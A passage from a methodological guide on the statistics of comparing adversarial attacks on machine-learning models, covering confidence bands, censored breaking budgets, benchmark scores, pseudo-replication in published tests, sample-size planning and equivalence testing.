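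In this model, the advantage changes at the same rate on every image, apart from the noise in e_ik. If the rate varies between images, the standard error of β1 is too small. Suppose the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, e_ik has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 1,000 images at five budgets. The true standard error is 0.0064, but the model gives about 0.0033, so a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of about 31%. Adding a separate slope for each image, v_i·log ε_k, fixes this. If every image has results at every budget, a t-test on the individual slopes is simpler and gives essentially the same answer.

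A significant β1 doesn't prove that the curves cross. Both attacks return the original image at a budget of zero, so any lead grows from zero. A positive β1 may mean only that a larger budget leaves more room for the better attack to pull ahead, and a negative one may mean that A's lead shrinks without disappearing. A straight line can also miss a change, as with differences of 0, +0.3 and 0, which have a slope of zero. To detect any pattern of change, the researcher can treat the budgets as separate categories and test whether all the mean differences are equal. Hotelling's T² test, which extends the t-test to several means, is one option.

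### Finding where it changes

A simultaneous confidence band shows where each attack leads. It's a set of intervals, one per budget, that together contain all the true mean differences in 95% of experiments. The bootstrap can produce one:

1. Compute the mean difference and its standard error at each budget.
2. Draw images at random with replacement, keeping each image's results at all budgets together.
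3. At each budget, compute how far the new mean lies from the original one, in standard errors, and record the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat this perhaps 10,000 times and take the 95th percentile, c, of the recorded distances.
5. Draw each interval as the mean difference plus or minus c standard errors.

If the five test statistics have a correlation of 0.5, c is about 2.51, as in the previous section. With the mean differences from the first table and some plausible standard errors, the band is:

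| Budget | Mean difference | Standard error | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | +0.2 | 0.01 | +0.17 to +0.23 |
| 2/255 | +0.2 | 0.02 | +0.15 to +0.25 |
| 4/255 | +0.1 | 0.03 | +0.02 to +0.18 |
| 8/255 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.23 to +0.03 |
| 16/255 | −0.2 | 0.06 | −0.35 to −0.05 |

Attack A is better up to 4/255 and attack B is better at 16/255, so their ranking reverses somewhere between those budgets. The band covers only the five budgets tested, so it can't be used to compare the attacks at 12/255.

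### The smallest budget that breaks an image

The natural summary of success is the smallest budget at which each attack breaks the image. Some attacks search for this budget directly. For attacks that work within a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues ran a binary search over the budget for each image. A binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. FGSM's falling success rates showed that it sometimes fails at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one, so the search may miss the smallest budget that works. Trying every budget in a fixed list is slower but doesn't rely on this assumption.

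Some images remain unbroken at the largest budget, so the budget needed to break them is unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient leaves a study before the event being studied occurs. *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (Potter, Maxenti and Everett, 2023) describes the standard method, right censoring, which records the last time the patient was known to be event-free. For an unbroken image, the equivalent is the largest budget tried.

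Here are six images with a largest budget of 16/255, in units of 1/255:

| Image | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| 5 | 10 | none | more than +6 |
| 6 | none | none | unknown |

Dropping the two censored images gives an average difference of 1.75 in A's favour, but discards image 5, where A does best. Treating "none" as infinite makes the average undefined. A sign test still works, since A needs the smaller budget on four images and B on one. If the size of the difference matters, the researcher can replace "none" with 16, which gives an average difference of 13/6, or 2.17. The estimand is then the average difference in budget, with each budget capped at 16/255.

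This capped average is also the area between the two robustness curves. An image that A breaks at 6/255 counts as robust from 0 to 6/255 and as broken after that, so it adds 6 to the total area. Dividing by the number of images gives areas of 45/6 = 7.5 for A and 58/6 = 9.67 for B, and the difference is 2.17 again. Because each area is an average over images, anyone who has the results for each image can run a paired t-test on the difference.

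Sheatsley and colleagues show how a summary that depends on one threshold can mislead. They first ranked attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%, and treated attacks that never did so as needing an infinite budget. DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy steeply with almost no budget but never got it below 1%, so they ranked 136th and 137th out of 192 attacks designed for the ℓ2 norm. Sheatsley and colleagues considered both clearly superior on the plotted curves, and ranked attacks by area instead.

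### Scoring attacks against the best known result

Benchmarks often compare each attack's area with that of the best attack available. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, it takes the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. These minima form the curve of an imaginary best attack. The score, called local optimality, is

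(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve),

where ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best result on every image, and 0 means that it broke nothing within ε₀. The global score is the average over several models. Dividing in this way is necessary because, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out, the plain area depends on clean accuracy and can't be compared fairly across models.

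Suppose A breaks three images at budgets of 2, 4 and 6, and B breaks them at 1, 6 and 6. The best results are 1, 4 and 6, so ε₀ is 6. The areas are 4.00 for A, 4.33 for B and 3.67 for the best curve. A scores 2.00/2.33 = 0.857 and B scores 1.67/2.33 = 0.714.

Adding a fourth image that both attacks break at 60 changes the scores to 0.994 and 0.988. The gap shrinks from 14 points to less than one, even though neither attack has changed. This happens because the hardest image sets ε₀, and a large ε₀ pushes every reasonable attack's score towards 1.

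Small gaps in this score are therefore hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, a targeted version of APGD scored 97.6% and ordinary APGD scored 97.5%. The ranking table ranks one above the other but reports no interval or test. AttackBench already stores the smallest change for every image, so a paired interval could be computed without running new attacks.

Differences between implementations can be far larger. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in one software library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues observe that the library used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. The result of a test comparing APGD with another attack would depend heavily on which implementation the researcher used.

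Sheatsley and colleagues use a similar reference, the Pareto Ensemble Attack. At each budget, it takes the lowest accuracy that any single attack reached, and an attack's score is the area between its curve and this envelope. AttackBench sets a stricter standard by picking the best attack separately for each image. If one attack fools the model on half the images at 8/255 and another fools it on the other half, the envelope is at 50% accuracy but AttackBench's best curve is at zero.

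An attack's score on one model may be a poor predictor of its score on another. In one comparison on MNIST, the ten attacks closest to the envelope on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a model trained to resist attacks.

### What 1,690 Wilcoxon tests counted as a pair

Sheatsley and colleagues then tested which components make an attack strong. Each of their 1,690 hypotheses has the form "component X is better than component Y under condition Z". They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a Bonferroni-style threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 1,536 of the hypotheses passed. They also reported an effect size with each p-value, calculated as the share of pairs in which component X had the smaller area.

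| First component against second | Condition | Model training | p | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps against FAB's optimiser | MNIST | ordinary | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 99% |
| Cross-entropy against Carlini and Wagner's loss | no change of variables | ordinary | < 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 61% |
| Cross-entropy against the right class's logit | malware data | adversarial | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 69% |
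| Adam optimiser against plain gradient steps | malware data | adversarial | < 10⁻⁵ | 46% |

The figure 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ is roughly the smallest number that a computer can store at full precision in the usual 64-bit format, so it reflects a limit of the software. The same p-value is listed for a component that won 99% of pairs and for one that won 69%. In the last row, Adam is listed as better although it had the smaller area in fewer than half the pairs. Its wins may have been larger than its losses, or the test may have been two-sided and detected an advantage for the other optimiser, and the p-value doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

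The p-values are this small because the tests count pairs of attacks. The two attacks in a pair differ in one component, and the test compares their median areas over ten trials. Each of the four optimisers appears in 144 of the 576 attacks, so comparing two optimisers on MNIST gives 144 pairs. With 144 pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value the exact Wilcoxon test can give is 2/2¹⁴⁴, or about 10⁻⁴³. A p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ requires at least 1,024 pairs.

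Each pair of attacks must therefore have entered the test many times. The most likely source is the definition of the budget, which adds computing time to the size of the change:

budget = size of change + θ × time.

The study repeated its analysis under three norms, with θ rising from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. An attack's area at θ = 1.0 is nearly the same as its area at θ = 1.1, so counting each as a separate observation is large-scale pseudo-replication. The paper also reports factoring the number of trials into the p-values, which may have multiplied the number of observations again.

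The effect sizes are much more informative. Plain gradient steps win 99% of pairs, which is strong evidence that they beat FAB's optimiser in this collection of attacks on MNIST. But none of the p-values here measure how the result would vary with new images, because the test uses results already averaged over images.

### When the budgets are the sample

In the study that attacked a malware detector, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, the budgets themselves were the sample. The researchers ran a paired t-test on the success rates of FGSM and PGD across eight budgets:

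| ε | FGSM | PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 2.9 |
| 0.02 | 23.2% | 19.7% | 3.5 |
| 0.03 | 28.6% | 24.4% | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 4.3 |
| 0.075 | 38.9% | 32.5% | 6.4 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 9.2 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 9.2 |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 7.5 |

The methods section describes a test on eight pairs of rates, and the reported p-value is consistent with that. Eight pairs leave seven degrees of freedom, for which t = 5.234 gives p = 0.0012, close to the reported 0.00112. A test on the 1,195 files would have had over a thousand degrees of freedom and a far smaller p-value. However, the reported t statistics don't match the paper's table. The eight differences in the table give a paired t of 6.6, compared with the reported 5.234, and an unpaired test on the same rates gives about 1.0, compared with the reported 4.917.

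The test would be unsound even if the arithmetic were correct. A t-test generalises from a sample to the population it came from, but the researchers chose these eight budgets rather than sampling them. The eight gaps also aren't independent, because they come from the same files and the same two models. Adding eight more budgets, each with the same gap as its neighbour, would raise the paired t from 6.6 to 9.7 and lower the p-value from 0.0003 to less than one in ten million, even though the researchers had added no new files.

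The test shows that FGSM leads consistently over this range, which is already obvious from the table, but it can't show whether FGSM would lead on other files.

The published rates are enough for a rough test of the whole budget range. At each budget, the unpaired standard error of the gap between FGSM and PGD over 1,195 files is between 1.6 and 2.0 points. Pairing would almost certainly make it smaller. The gap averages 5.9 points across budgets, and the standard error of that average can't exceed the average of the standard errors, which is 1.9. FGSM's average lead is therefore at least 3.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below 0.002. So FGSM probably beats PGD on new files of this kind, at least for this pair of models.

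The Friedman test can go wrong in the same way. It ranks several methods within each block (a dataset, for example) and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. For k methods and n blocks, its statistic is

12n / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (R_j − (k + 1)/2)²,

where R_j is the average rank of method j. For given average ranks, the statistic is proportional to the number of blocks, so repeated blocks inflate it directly.

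Potter and colleagues used it to compare six ways of training models that predict survival times. They treated each combination of ten medical datasets, twelve perturbation sizes and two perturbation methods as a block, giving 240 blocks. A comparison of six attacks instead of six training methods would have the same structure.

Some of these blocks are exact copies, because neither perturbation method changes the data at a perturbation size of zero. The ten unperturbed datasets give a statistic of 12.8 and p = 0.025 on the concordance index, which measures how well a model orders patients by risk. Counting each dataset twice, once for each perturbation method, doubles the statistic to 25.6 and lowers p to 0.0001.

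The training methods still differ significantly without the extra blocks. At a perturbation size of 0.1 under FGSM, the ten datasets alone give a statistic of 36.2, with a p-value of about one in a million. The comparisons between individual pairs of methods are more doubtful, because whether a small difference in rank is significant can depend on the number of blocks. Averaging each method's results within a dataset and then ranking the averages would give ten valid blocks, one per dataset.

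The average rank also hides a change in which method is best. Under FGSM, the paper's own method has the best average rank on the concordance index at every perturbation size up to 0.8, but PGD training is ahead at 0.9 and 1.0.

### Equal budgets or equal success

The vertical gap between two robustness curves is the difference in success rates at a given budget, and the horizontal gap is the difference in the budget needed to reach a given success rate. The two gaps can lead to opposite conclusions when the outcome is something other than success, such as how visible the changes are.

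*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks built on one image classifier and scored on several. It measured visibility with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. At a budget of 16/255, PGD was much less visible by this measure than a stronger attack, OPS (0.155 versus 0.293), but it succeeded on 32% of images while OPS succeeded on 96%.

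The researchers then varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. The stronger attacks needed much smaller budgets to reach 32% success, and at that rate they were less visible than PGD. The reversal also affects attacks designed to be stealthy. In a second experiment, at a success rate of about 63%, three of these had LPIPS values of 0.156, 0.162 and 0.320, while OPS combined with the researchers' own method had 0.042. The paper gives no intervals for these figures. With 1,000 images, the largest gaps are probably reliable, but the order of 0.156 and 0.162 may not be.

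Matching also shows that FGSM's longer changes don't explain its lead in the malware study. At equal ε, PGD's changes were 16% to 23% shorter than FGSM's in ℓ2 length. But FGSM at ε = 0.10 succeeded about as often as PGD at ε = 0.20 (45.4% against 45.2%). FGSM's length is proportional to ε, and PGD's length at 0.20 was 77% of FGSM's at the same ε, so FGSM needed only 0.10/(0.77 × 0.20), or 65%, of PGD's length to reach about the same success rate.

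A confidence interval for a matched comparison has to include the uncertainty in the matched budgets, because the budget at which an attack reaches 32% success is an estimate that would differ slightly with other images. The bootstrap accounts for this if it recomputes the matched budgets in every resample. Matching is also possible only at success rates that both attacks reach. If the weaker attack never gets past 50%, none of its budgets can be matched to the stronger attack's 96%.

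Two attacks with equal success rates may have succeeded on different images, so a difference in how visible their perturbations are could come partly from the images. Comparing the smallest budget each attack needs to succeed on the same image avoids this problem. But for an attacker who must stay within 8/255, the relevant comparison is at that budget, because an advantage at other budgets doesn't help.

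## How many samples are needed

A comparison may show no significant difference because the attacks are about equally strong, or because the sample was too small to detect a difference. Researchers can check the second possibility before running either attack. To do so, they need to know the sample size at which a significant result becomes possible and the much larger size at which it becomes likely.

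### The smallest possible p-value

The sign-flip, signed-rank and sign tests all count sign patterns. With n nonzero differences there are 2ⁿ patterns, and the strongest possible result has all n differences on the same side. Only that pattern and its mirror image are as extreme, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

2/2ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

An exact two-sided paired test on five images cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so it can never reach significance at the 0.05 level. With six images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. Testing at five budgets with a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, which requires at least eight images, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.016 with seven and 0.0078 with eight.

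The t-test has no such floor. Differences of 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102 on three images give a p-value of about 0.00003. Nearly all of that apparent certainty comes from assuming the differences are normally distributed, which three images are too few to confirm.

For McNemar's test, the effective sample size is the number of discordant pairs. If two attacks disagree on only five of 1,000 images, the exact test can't show which is better, even if all five favour the same attack. The mid-p version would narrowly reject the null hypothesis if all five did.

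*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of language-model agents, calculated the statistical power of its own design. Each benchmark had 60 tasks, and the test needed at least six changed outcomes, all in the same direction, to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. A method that truly improved 5% of tasks would improve three of the 60 on average, so the test would detect it only 7.9% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

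The smallest observed difference that can be significant is six changes out of 60, or 10 percentage points. The paper calls this the minimum detectable effect, but a true improvement of 10 points would produce six or more changes only 56% of the time. Reaching 80% power requires a true improvement of about 13 points.

### The sample-size formula

A two-sided test rejects when the mean difference is more than z_{1−α/2} standard errors from zero, where α is the significance level and z_p is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. To pass that cutoff with 80% probability, the true difference δ has to lie another z_{0.8} = 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The standard error is σ_d/√n, where σ_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Solving for n gives

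n = (z_{1−α/2} + z_{power})² · σ_d² / δ².

With σ_d = 0.5, δ = 0.05, 80% power and α = 0.05, the required sample size is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 100, or about 785 images. Halving δ would quadruple it.

Correcting for several tests costs less than people might expect. The next table uses the same σ_d and δ, and tests every hypothesis at the Bonferroni threshold:

| Tests in the family | Threshold | Images for an exact test to be able to reject | Images for 80% power |
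|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 785 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 8 | 1,168 |
| 13 | 0.0038 | 10 | 1,393 |
| 120 | 0.00042 | 13 | 1,910 |
| 666 | 0.000075 | 15 | 2,306 |

The last row has the same threshold as *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared 37 language models in all 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power rose from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations after correcting for the 666 tests. Detecting an effect of 0.28 after correction would take about three times as many observations. Holm's procedure needs somewhat fewer.

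Miller gives the same formula for language-model tests but splits the variance into the variation between questions in the true difference between models and the noise from rerunning a model on the same question. Averaging over K runs divides the second part by K. In his example, a variance of 1/9 and a difference of 0.03 require 969 questions. As noted earlier, the correct variance for his assumptions is 1/12, which lowers the number to 727.

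The split also shows whether to use computation on more images or more seeds. In the earlier example, the paired difference had a standard deviation of 0.4 between images and 0.2 between repeated runs on the same image. Detecting a difference of 0.05 then takes 628 images with one run each, or 528 images with five runs each, which is more than four times as many runs in total. Even with unlimited runs per image, the test would still need about 500 images.

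### Estimating σ_d from a pilot

Researchers rarely know σ_d in advance, but they can estimate it with a pilot. They run both attacks at every planned budget on perhaps 50 images outside the final test set, then compute the standard deviation of the paired differences at each budget.

The variance estimate from a pilot is uncertain. With 50 pilot images and normally distributed differences, the true variance could plausibly be 0.70 to 1.55 times the estimate, so a plan for 785 images might need anywhere from 550 to 1,220. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises adding a margin for this uncertainty. One reasonable choice is to use the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval for the variance, which would raise 785 to about 950. Skewed or heavy-tailed losses call for both a larger pilot and a larger margin.

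Ten images are too few for a pilot. The ten differences at 4/255 used in earlier sections have a standard deviation of 0.228, which suggests 163 images for a δ of 0.05, but the uncertainty range for that estimate is about 80 to 540 images.

A pilot is a poor source for δ, which should be the smallest difference that would matter to someone choosing between the attacks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models editing R code, took both δ and the standard deviation from a pilot of 42 pairs. They were 0.119 and 0.309, which gave a sample size of 55 pairs per model. (The formula above gives 53, and using the t distribution adds about two.) Even if the 42 pairs were independent, the standard error of the pilot effect was 0.048, so the true effect could easily have been half as large. Detecting an effect that size would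 take about 210 pairs.

More seriously, the study notes that its planning calculation counted pairs but ignored how many tasks they came from. The final design ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, making 468 pairs per model. Repeats of a task were so similar that the variance of the mean was 2.4 to 12.4 times what independent pairs would give. In the worst case, the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 38 independent ones. The study concludes that adding tasks, not repeats, would have increased its power.

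### Sample sizes for success rates

When the outcome is success, the paired difference is +1, −1 or 0, and its variance follows from the share of images on which the attacks disagree:

σ_d² = p_disc − δ².

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) uses this variance to plan comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. The designer commits to a disagreement rate before seeing any results and calculates which differences the benchmark can detect. Choosing a rate at the high end of what is plausible makes the plan cautious. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) drops the small δ² term and turns the formula round to give the minimum detectable effect, the true difference that a study would detect with 80% probability:

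MDE ≈ 2.80 · √(p_disc/n).

In the earlier example, the two attacks had different outcomes on 62 of 1,000 images, so the minimum detectable effect was 2.2 points. The observed difference of 1.8 points was significant, but a repeat of the experiment could easily fail to detect a true difference of that size. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,500 images, or about 12,100 for each attack if the two attacks ran on different images.

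The minimum detectable effect depends on how often the two attacks disagree, as well as on n. Detecting a one-point difference takes far fewer images for two versions of APGD that disagree on 2% of images than for PGD and a random search that disagree on 30%. At n = 200, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points for the first pair, which can differ by at most 2 points, and 10.8 points for the second. The video paper makes a similar point about its field, where a finding of no significant difference with 200 questions "establishes very little".

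### Why power differs between budgets

The same 1,000 images can be plenty at one budget and far too few at another, because both δ and σ_d change with the budget. Suppose these are the true values for two attacks:

| Budget | True difference | σ_d | Power with 1,000 images | Images for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.05 | over 99% | 196 |
| 4/255 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 89% | 785 |
| 8/255 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 98% | 502 |
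| 16/255 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 18% | 7,064 |

At 16/255, both attacks drive most images close to the highest loss the program can record, so the average difference between the attacks shrinks. Their losses still differ greatly on a few unsaturated images, which keeps the standard deviation high. The result at this budget would therefore probably not be significant. The data would support the conclusion that attack A loses its advantage at large budgets only if the confidence interval excluded an advantage as large as the one at 8/255.

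Success rates can saturate completely. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of them, RD-VLA, completed 89.2% of its simulated tasks without an attack and none under ten-step PGD at either 4/255 or 8/255. More episodes would be very unlikely to show a difference in success between those two budgets, because the observed rate is already zero at both.

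The researchers therefore also measured how far the attack moved the robot's actions. The average shift was 1.510 at the smaller budget and 1.536 at the larger, with standard errors of 0.016 and 0.009. The increase of 0.026 is 1.4 times the standard error of an unpaired difference, although the researchers describe it as well within the standard error. The runs at the two budgets were matched, so a paired test might have found a small increase.

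A pilot at every budget, run before the full experiment, shows where success rates saturate. The researcher can then choose a sample size large enough for whichever budget relevant to the claim needs the most samples, or drop the budgets at which both attacks always succeed.

### Intervals from small samples

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), so they need a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well CLT-based confidence intervals work with few scores. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong questions. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets from each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for one model's success rate contained the true rate only 92.5% of the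 time.

They also simulated paired comparisons. They drew a success rate for each of two models and a correlation, which was usually positive and averaged one third. For each question, they drew two correlated normal numbers, one per model, with means set to give those success rates, and counted a model as correct if its number was above zero. The paper plots the results without giving percentages. It reports that for small samples, all the non-Bayesian methods tested, including the paired CLT interval, fell well short of their stated coverage. A Bayesian interval that models the pairing did best.

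The standard paired interval shrinks to zero width when a sample has no discordant pairs, which can happen often in small samples. Suppose attack A alone breaks 1% of images, B never breaks an image that A misses, and the sample has 100 images. The sample then has a 37% chance of containing no discordant pairs, so the interval's actual coverage is only 63%.

The problem is milder when the attacks have similar success rates. In simulations with fixed success rates, Bowyer and colleagues found that the paired CLT and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage when the two true rates were equal, but the Bayesian interval became clearly better as the rates moved apart. Their results therefore cast more doubt on estimates of large differences than on tests of whether two attacks differ at all.

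Their paired Bayesian method is poorly suited to comparing strong attacks. It draws 10,000 combinations of success rates and correlation from a prior distribution, then weights each by how well it fits the data. In the example with 62 discordant images out of 1,000, the underlying correlation is about 0.98. Only about ten draws would have a correlation that high, and most of those would have the wrong success rates. Arawjo (2026) reports in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a Bayesian paired method, apparently this one, gets worse beyond about 125 items. A likely cause is that too few draws fit the data well. The Bonett–Price interval avoids this problem and works at any sample size.

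Miller disagrees less with Bowyer and colleagues than their titles suggest. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept CLT intervals for evaluations with thousands of questions, but deliberately don't name a sample size at which the CLT becomes safe. For a comparison on 1,000 images, the main danger is that subgroups will be too small. Dividing the images among ten classes leaves 100 per class, and keeping only those the model classified correctly may leave 50.

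### What carries over to loss

Miller's formulas apply to any score with finite variance, so they work for losses without modification. It is still necessary to count independent images, and pairing still helps.

The figure of 92.5% does not carry over to losses because it describes right-or-wrong scores. The variance of those scores depends on their average, so the estimated uncertainty falls to zero when all the results are identical. This almost never happens with losses unless they saturate. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian models for success rates do not apply directly to losses either. Bowyer and colleagues also reject t-intervals for small samples because the intervals can be wider than the whole range of possible success rates, but this objection does not hold for cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

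For losses, the problem is skewness. A t-interval misses the true mean exactly as often as the matching t-test wrongly rejects it, so Urbano's error rates for the t-test also give the interval's coverage. With 50 differences and a skewness of 5, a 95% t-interval covers the true mean only 90.2% of the time. An interval from 50 skewed losses can therefore be about as unreliable as one from 100 right-or-wrong scores.

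The warning about the bootstrap does apply here. Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow in small samples. Arawjo, who simulated samples below 100 with several kinds of score, also advises against it, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. His simulations mostly cover pass-or-fail results, ratings and scores with a fixed range. The earlier ten-image example showed the same problem for unbounded losses.

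### Thirteen tests on twelve cells

The robot study by Trinh and colleagues, published in July 2026, used a sample close to the minimum size. It compared three models: OpenVLA-OFT, which acts without reasoning; DeepThinkVLA, which first writes out a plan; and RD-VLA, which reasons in an internal loop. Each model ran on four suites of tasks with three random seeds. The average success over 50 episodes for each combination of suite and seed counted as one observation, which gave 12 observations per condition.

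With 12 pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value of the signed-rank test is 2/4,096, or 0.00049. The paper made 13 tests with Holm's correction, so its strictest threshold was 0.0038, and 12 cells were enough to pass it. Three tests used a paired t-test and came out below 0.001. Dividing the other printed values by Holm's multipliers recovers the unadjusted ones:

| Test | Unadjusted p | Multiplier | Printed | Correct Holm value |
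|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT against RD-VLA, image noise | 0.00049 | 10 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| RD-VLA, clean against image noise | 0.00049 | 9 | 0.0044 | 0.0049 |
| OFT, clean against image noise | 0.00049 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0049 |
| OFT, weaker against stronger action noise | 0.00049 | 7 | 0.0034 | 0.0049 |
| OFT, clean against PGD | 0.00049 | 6 | 0.0029 | 0.0049 |
| OFT, FGSM against PGD | 0.00098 | 5 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
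| OFT, clean against FGSM at 8/255 | 0.00195 | 4 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| DeepThinkVLA against OFT, image noise | 0.102 | 3 | 0.3047 | 0.3047 |
| OFT, clean against FGSM at 2/255 | at least 0.5 | 2 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DeepThinkVLA, clean against image noise | 0.886 | 1 | 0.8858 | 1.0000 |

The paper's adjusted p-values omit the last step of Holm's method, which raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it. As a result, five tests with identical evidence have five different p-values, and 0.8858 follows 1.0000. Correcting this changes five entries but none of the conclusions. The last row also lists 13 observations, although the design has only 12 cells.

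Image noise lowered OFT's success rate from 96.5% to 89.0%, while PGD lowered it to 18.2%. Despite this difference, both results have the same unadjusted p-value, 0.00049. This is the smallest p-value a signed-rank test on 12 pairs can give, and both comparisons reach it because the clean run did better in every cell.

The choice of test affected the p-values more than the size of the effect did. Under noise, DeepThinkVLA outperformed RD-VLA by 6.50 standard deviations and OFT outperformed it by 6.58. The p-value was below 0.001 for DeepThinkVLA and 0.0049 for OFT, only because the two comparisons used different tests, chosen based on a Shapiro–Wilk test for normality.

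Twelve also overstates the sample size, because the three seeds in each suite share the same ten tasks and their results are not fully independent. If the four suites were the units, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/16, or 0.125, and no difference could be significant. Averaging over seeds and analysing the 40 tasks would be a better compromise, although tasks in the same suite also resemble each other. RD-VLA's drop from 89.2% to 14.8% under noise is too large for these problems to cast doubt on it, at least for these tasks and this model, but the close comparisons are much less certain.

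DeepThinkVLA outperformed OFT by 3.7 points under noise, with an adjusted p-value of 0.30. The main text rightly calls this inconclusive, but an appendix reports a bootstrap probability of 0.997 for the full ranking of the three models. With 12 cells, a bootstrap can easily overstate certainty.

### When no difference is found

A p-value of 0.30 means that the data are compatible with no difference between two methods, but they are usually compatible with a range of real differences too, so it does not show that the methods are equal. Calculating the test's power from the observed difference adds no information, because the p-value already determines it. For example, a result at exactly p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%. The minimum detectable effect or a confidence interval is more informative.

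To support a claim that two attacks perform nearly equally, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin m, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction. The usual method, TOST (two one-sided tests), tests separately whether the difference is above −m and whether it is below +m. If both tests reject at the 5% level, researchers conclude that the attacks are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

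Suppose A leads B by 0.01 at 16/255, σ_d is 0.5 and the margin is 0.05:

| Images | Standard error | p for a difference | 90% interval | p for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.84 | −0.07 to 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.53 | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.006 |

Neither sample shows a significant difference, but only the larger one shows that any difference is small. If the attacks are equal, this test needs about 860 images for 80% power, slightly more than the 785 needed to detect a difference of 0.05. If the true difference is half the margin, it needs about 2,470 images.

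Trinh and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether DeepThinkVLA's written plan protects it from noise. Removing the plan lowered success under noise by 1.5 points, from 92.7% to 91.2% (p = 0.35). The paper reports an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, so the standard deviation between cells is about 5.4 points and the standard error about 1.55. The observed drop is therefore (5 − 1.5)/1.55 = 2.26 standard errors below the 5-point equivalence margin. This gives a p-value of about 0.022, close to the reported 0.021, so the two versions are equivalent within 5 points.

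The conclusion depends on the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the p-value would be about 0.38. A margin of 5 points is wide for a model that fails on only 7.3% of episodes, because a rise to 12.3% would count as negligible. The paper reports no detectable benefit from the plan, but does not claim that the plan has none.

They also compared the two versions episode by episode. They reported 700 pairs, although the 12 cells should contain only 600. In 52 pairs, one version succeeded and the other failed, and these discordant pairs split 31 to 21 (p = 0.21). They put the smallest detectable difference at roughly 5 percentage points, but their calculation is right only for success rates near 50%. Calculated from the discordant pairs, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.9 points. Both figures treat episodes of the same task as independent, so the real sensitivity is probably lower.

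A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. In the first section's example with 1,000 images, A led B by 0.03 with a standard error of 0.014. The 90% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.053, so A is significantly better than B but also equivalent to it within a margin of 0.06. The margin has to be chosen before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just wide enough to contain it.

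For the same reason, five disagreements in 1,000 images are more informative than the exact McNemar test suggests. If all five favour A, the test can't establish that A is better. But the 90% Bonett–Price interval for A's advantage runs from 0.07 to 0.93 percentage points, so the data show that the two success rates are within one percentage point of each other.

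## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

A reader can redo a test only if the paper says what counted as an observation, and several of the papers discussed so far did not. This list covers what a reader needs:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The outcome, the summary (mean, median or share), both attacks, the model and the population of inputs |
| Inputs | How many there are, how the researchers drew them, and what they excluded |
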